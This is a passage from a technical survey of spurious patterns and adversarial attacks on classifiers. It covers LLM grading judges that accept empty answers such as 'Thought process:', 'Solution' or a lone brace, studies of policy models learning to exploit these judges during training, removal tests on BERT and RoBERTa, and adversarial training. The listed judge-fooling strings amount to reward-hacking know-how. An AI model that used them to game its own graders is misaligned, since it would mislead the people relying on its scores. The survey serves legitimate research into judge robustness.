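Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to add empty answers, all labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had another model write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restates the question without working anything out. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added answers.

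The original Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty answers, and the resulting Master-RM-7B accepted 0.1%. Most of this improvement came from fine-tuning on the 160,000 answers. Multi-sub RM, the same model fine-tuned on those answers without the additions, accepted only 1.1%. The additions matter more in the worst case, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Ordinary grading hardly changed, with human agreement of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

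Gupta and Joshi point out that this remedy has been tested only offline. Nobody has trained a model against the repaired judge to see whether the model finds another weakness. They describe a similar repair that was tested this way. Fine-tuning a judge on the strings that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses that had occurred before. A fresh search against the repaired judges, a kind of retest that the beer-review predictor lacked, still found strings that they accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

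### Accepted answers that nobody exploits

A judge's false-positive rate doesn't determine which of its errors a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answers on seven judges. They then trained a small language model against these judges, producing $N=256$ responses per training step. They multiplied the rate $\hat p$ at which the untrained model gives an answer by the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for that answer:

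$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses of a given kind per step. An answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. An answer that the model gives only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the answer with the highest exposure. The answer with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of those runs.

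Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in an initial round of fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were of these kinds. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned a reward legitimately. Their results therefore show what determines which error comes first, but not how often a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues saw would happen without planted answers.

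They also audited newer judges. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other answers. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems and almost nothing else. A test using only the ten answers from 2025 would have left out the brace and made this judge look safe.

### Products and research copies

MalConv and BBDNN are research networks. Perasso and colleagues used publicly available versions trained on a public dataset. Amich and Eshete used one published classifier and trained the others themselves. Antivirus products contain machine-learning components, but none of these studies tested a product. We therefore don't know whether any product relies on slack, or whether its other components would catch a file that fooled the network.

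The judges are closer to systems in use. Zhao and colleagues queried the commercial products GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet over the internet, and anyone can download the same Qwen and Llama weights and use them for grading. But a working judge also includes a prompt, which can greatly change the attack success rate. With one prompt that left out the question, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" for 12% of MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question, but with a different prompt and selection of problems, the same model accepted it 86% of the time. A model's published rate may therefore be far from its rate in someone else's grading system.

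Query-only access was enough to measure the commercial judges' false-positive rates, since a fixed list of answers needs no gradients, but not to find out why "Solution" works on GPT-4o. As with Jev, outsiders can't check the word against the training data or fine-tune a copy on data without it. They also may not know which model they tested. Zhao and colleagues list the same version, "2025-01-01-preview", for GPT-4o and o1, which suggests that it identifies the interface rather than the model. If OpenAI has since changed either model, repeating the test could give a different rate, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model or the test caused the difference.

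## Removing the pattern, and attacks that exploit no pattern

Most of the attacks described so far add something to an input, and their success rate is how often the label changes. A high success rate shows that the added pattern can decide the label, but not how many of the classifier's ordinary predictions it decides, because that also depends on how often the pattern occurs in unaltered inputs.

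### How many ordinary predictions a pattern decides

Suppose a pattern occurs in 1% of ordinary inputs, and adding it to other inputs flips the label 90% of the time. If it has the same effect where it occurs naturally, it decides at most 0.9% of ordinary predictions. A pattern that occurs in 60% of inputs and flips the label only 20% of the time could decide up to 12%. The rare pattern looks far worse by attack success rate, but the common one may decide about 13 times as many predictions.

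The true shares are probably lower, because a pattern usually accompanies the label it predicts. Take the earlier example of a date that multiplies the odds of "positive" by 7.4. If the rest of a review makes "positive" 90% likely, the date raises the probability to 98.5%, and deleting the date leaves the label unchanged. The date decides the label only where the rest of the review points the other way. The share of ordinary predictions that a pattern decides is therefore

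$$P(\text{pattern present})\times P(\text{label changes on removal}\mid\text{pattern present})$$

An attack that adds the pattern measures neither factor. Counting measures the first factor, but measuring the second requires a removal test, which deletes the pattern from an input without changing the true label.

### Patterns written as small programs

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automated removal test for text classifiers. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

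GPT-4o first reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis contains "no", "never" or any of 19 other negation words. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from a sample of 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after a second model, Qwen3-32B, helped check the code and the researchers merged near-duplicates.

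For each pattern and label, the researchers then computed the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. They kept a pattern if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 and statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, both in 70% of the sample and in the remaining 30%. From these, they chose the ten patterns that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

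The screen uses only the data, so the researchers then looked at the models' predictions. They selected pairs where the pattern is present but the true label $y$ is not the label $t$ that the pattern predicts, and measured how often the model answers $t$ anyway:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P\big(f(x)=t\mid \text{pattern present},\;y\neq t\big)$$

This is the targeted attack success rate, measured with naturally occurring patterns instead of inserted ones. The baseline is the same rate for pairs without the pattern. The rate was significantly higher for pairs with the pattern, for all ten patterns and on both models, but those pairs may also differ from the others in other ways. For instance, two sentences that share many words may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

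The removal test addresses this. GPT-4o rewrites a pair as lightly as it can so that the pattern disappears and the true label stays the same. The pattern's own code checks that it has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, which turns pair $x_i$ into $x_i^-$, the researchers recorded the change in the probability of the label the pattern predicts, and averaged it over the $N$ pairs:

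$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_t(x_i^-)-p_t(x_i)\big]$$

They counted a pattern as confirmed if the average drop exceeded 3 percentage points and the probability of such a result by chance was below 1% in a paired test.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

The removal test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Each pattern had the same outcome in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with changes in percentage points that apparently refer to BERT. The share of pairs with each pattern is derived from the published coverage and precision.

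| Pattern | Predicts | Share of pairs | Odds ratio | Change on removal | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 76% | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| They share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 24% | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 5% | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 20% | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
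| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2% | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 0.4% | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio occurs in only 0.4% of pairs, so it can determine at most 0.4% of predictions, however strongly a model relies on it. Shared words have a much lower odds ratio but occur in three quarters of the pairs.

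Ravuru and Srivastava cite the unconfirmed pattern in the last row as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee reliance, but this evidence is thin. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing a negation word, but the test used 27 pairs instead of 421. They acknowledge that a test this small had only about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect, though they still lean towards no reliance. It seems safer to call this pattern undecided. Their claim has better support from RoBERTa, where a test of the pattern in the fifth row used 78 pairs and found almost no effect (p = 0.91).

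An average drop in probability doesn't determine how many labels change. Entailment pairs that share more than two words make up about 30% of the sample. If 15% of these pairs lost nearly all their probability of "entailment" and the rest lost none, about 4% of all predictions would change. If the probability for every such pair fell from 95% to 80%, the average drop would be about the same, but no predictions would change.

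### Sentiment words and insults

On two datasets of film reviews, the patterns that passed the statistical screen were lists of opinion words, such as "superb" or "terrible". The removal test confirmed none of the 5 patterns on one dataset and none of the 8 on the other, with average drops of less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because opinion words are what the task measures and therefore aren't spurious.

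The removal test can't establish that, however, because it measures reliance, and a sentiment classifier ought to rely on "terrible". The null result more likely arose because each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o had to express the same opinion in other words, which the classifier could use instead. The reviews in one dataset also average 231 tokens, so a single word is seldom decisive. Opinion words can still be enough to decide a label when they aren't necessary for it. On another sentiment classifier, adding a three-word trigger containing "lifeless" changed more than 90% of correct predictions for positive reviews.

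On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the test confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. The largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably real evidence of toxicity, while several other patterns were mentions of race or religion.

### Edits that change more than the pattern

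An edit rarely removes one pattern and nothing else. In a published example, the hypothesis is that Nepal's temples can't take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". Neither word is on the list of 21 negation words, so the code counted the negation as gone, although the sentence is still negative. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this understate how much it relies on negation.

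Other side effects lead to overestimates of a pattern's effect. The same edit removed three other patterns and deleted "all" twice from the premise. By default, GPT-4o removes all the confirmed candidates in a text together, so the measured change is an upper bound for each one, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out. On CivilComments, removing interjections together with other patterns lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

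Edits can also change the true label. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept it, including 45 of the 50 edits to sentence pairs. If 10% of edits changed the label, and the model rightly lowered its probability by 80 points on those, the average would fall by 8 points, which is as large as the whole effect for negation words. The five failures among sentence pairs were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the real distortion is probably smaller.

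Because the edited pairs came from the training data, the model may be more confident about the originals than about any rewording, whether or not the rewording removes a pattern. A control edit that changes each pair to the same extent but keeps the pattern would measure this effect.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same dataset and received the same edited pairs, but three patterns affected only BERT. If the edits had changed the meaning, or if rewording alone had lowered the probability, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too. The comparison can't rule out these explanations for the six patterns that the test confirmed on both models.

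### Training that discourages the patterns

If a model relies on these patterns, training that discourages their use should improve its accuracy on data where they lead to wrong answers. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. After ordinary training, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS because it predicted "entailment" for almost every pair. Its accuracy was only 1% to 10% on the three kinds of pairs without entailment.

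Ravuru and Srivastava then trained BERT alongside a small model that sees only which patterns are present. The small model already captures what the patterns predict, so BERT gains less from learning them. The most successful version also gave extra weight to unusual combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points to 65.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%.

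This fits the removal results, but much of the gain doesn't depend on finding the right patterns. In a comparison without the extra weighting, the patterns raised BERT's score to 63.8%, and the ten single words with the highest PMI raised it to 60.5%. The word list produced about 70% of the improvement, even though single words can't express the overlap between two sentences. The word list's score comes from one training run, and scores vary by several points between runs.

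The researchers also looked for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Each example contains a preferred response and a rejected one. In one part of the benchmark, responses of over 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety part, apologies such as "sorry" were more common in preferred responses (odds ratio 25.5), although they may simply accompany proper refusals. The researchers had no reward model to test, so they did only discovery and statistical screening, and the results don't show that any reward model relies on length or apologies.

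### Success without a shared pattern

An attack can also succeed when there is no pattern to remove. If the attacker can choose a different edit for each input, as in the attack on the beer reviews, the successful edits may have nothing in common.

An attack can also succeed by damaging the text. Suppose it changes "terrible" to "terrib1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. People can still read the word, but a classifier may split it into fragments that it doesn't associate with any opinion. In this case, a high attack success rate results from the classifier's reliance on real evidence, the word "terrible". If the classifier gives most reviews damaged this way the same label, the rate will differ sharply between the classes.

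An attacker can fool an image classifier with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is computed for one particular image and is usually too faint to notice. The perturbation looks like meaningless noise, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it can work by changing features that really predict the label. Many researchers had for years treated the success of these attacks as an oddity of neural networks.

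They define a feature as a function $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a useful but non-robust feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted perturbations. On ordinary images the feature points to the right class on average, but a small change is enough to make it point to the wrong one.

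Their main experiment trained a network on images whose labels all look wrong to a person. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, added a faint perturbation that made an existing network classify it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on it. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, so the perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the class in unmodified images.

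### The replies of 2019

The experiment doesn't prove that everything in the perturbations was faint and brittle. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that traces of robust features, which a small perturbation can't reverse, had leaked into the altered images. He calculated that these features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the case he examined.

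A non-robust feature isn't necessarily a spurious pattern either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. The fine texture of fur might be an entangled feature, since it is brittle but is a real property of the animal. Only the artefacts are like the full stop in the beer reviews, and an attack success rate doesn't show which kind of feature the attack exploited.

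Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can succeed without using shared features at all. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design on CIFAR10. His attack looks for a perturbation that makes the attacked network $f$ answer $t$ while the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, keep giving the true label $y$. With $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer, it minimises

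$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

He then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search. The table gives the results of his attack and the standard one in per cent.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Largest change to any pixel value | 99.6 | 52.1 |
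| Nakkiran's | Largest change to any pixel value | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| Standard | Overall size | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Nakkiran's | Overall size | 99.3 | 1.7 |

The success rates on the attacked network are almost identical, so we can't tell from them which attack used features that other networks had also learned. The two attacks differ clearly in how well they transfer to other networks. Nakkiran also repeated the training experiment, always shifting the label to the next class on the list. With the standard attack, which limits the overall size of the perturbation, the new network classified 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With his own attack, it classified only 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label in 70.8% of cases, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible objects and found nothing useful in the perturbations.

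He adds a case in which the data contain no brittle feature to exploit. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, could be made to misclassify almost every test image with a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network, so the weakness came from memorising the mislabelled images.

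In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They had noted in a footnote to their paper that other causes are possible. They also saw his result as strengthening the link between transfer and features, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

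### Why resistance to perturbations can increase reliance

A low attack success rate can also mislead. The usual way to get one is adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to make the network fail and then trains the network on the result. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this training often increases the network's reliance on spurious patterns. If all adversarial perturbations exploited such patterns, the training should reduce that reliance.

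Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\sigma_\theta$ the typical size of its error without an attack, and $\epsilon$ the attacker's budget. With $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$, the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

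The term $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the most an attacker can change the model's output, where the norm used to measure $\theta$ depends on how the attacker is limited. A model can lower this term by spreading its weight over more features, though this may make its predictions on unattacked inputs slightly worse.

To see when spreading weight across features helps, suppose one core feature carries the whole signal and a spurious feature copies it almost perfectly. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1 and ignore the spurious one, or give each a weight of 0.5.

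| What the attacker's budget limits | Largest push, core feature alone | Largest push, weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ |
| Root of the sum of squared changes ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

Under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, the attacker has to divide the budget between the features, so the spurious copy makes the model harder to attack. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so the copy doesn't help unless its values are larger. If they are three times as large, a third of the weight is enough, and the largest push falls to $0.67\,\epsilon$. This is consistent with what Moayeri and colleagues found in their linear model, where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training increased reliance on spurious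 features, while $\ell_\infty$ training did so only when those features were larger in scale than the core ones.

### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

They tested this on 20 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The networks were ResNets of two sizes, and each size was trained with five budgets under the $\ell_2$ limit and five under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. For comparison, they used normally trained networks of both sizes.

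One test pastes objects onto backgrounds from photographs of either the same class or random classes. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap than normally trained networks. For the larger ResNet with the highest $\ell_2$ budget, switching to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained version.

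Waterbirds, another test with pasted backgrounds, involves classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this task and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the normal network of the same size.

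Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which complicates these comparisons. The larger ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 56.1% at the highest $\ell_2$ budget. A weaker network probably has smaller margins, so a misleading background could change more of its labels even if the network relied on backgrounds no more than before. On a dataset of blurred and noisy images, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as normal ones, but they lost a larger proportion on photographs of household objects in unusual settings. General weakness should have caused larger losses on both datasets, although the household photographs also changed the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

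The most direct evidence that relying on a spurious pattern can lower the attack success rate comes from an experiment that planted one. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR10 images red for five classes and green for the other five, varied the share of exceptions, and trained networks normally. On test images with the same correlation, the networks were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably. Accuracy rose by up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The tint shifted a colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the pixel limit in Nakkiran's attacks was about 0.03. If the limit here was similar, the attack was too weak to reverse the tint. An attack that swapped red for green might have succeeded far more often.

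### The 2026 analysis

The trade-off doesn't always appear. Even in the 2022 experiments, half of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had no larger background gap than normal ones. In further tests on wider ResNets, some $\ell_\infty$ networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the normal one did, a result that the linear theory doesn't explain.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out some of the conditions. They study two features, a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with it in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. Each feature forms two clusters, one per class, with means $\pm\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. Their measure of how easily a classifier can separate the clusters is

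$$m_n=\mu_n^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

They fit a linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the second classifier does worse, the perturbations have increased its reliance on that feature.

Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can lower accuracy when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one, as the earlier work would suggest. When the correlation is moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raise accuracy across a wide range of separabilities. They can also raise it when the correlation is strong, if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. The $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently raise accuracy.

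Wang and colleagues confirmed these results in simulations, including some with standard adversarial training, which updates the perturbations at every step. All the simulations used linear classifiers and two-dimensional artificial data. It is hard to measure how separable an object and its background are in real photographs, so one can't yet predict from this theory whether adversarial training will make a particular image classifier rely more or less on backgrounds.
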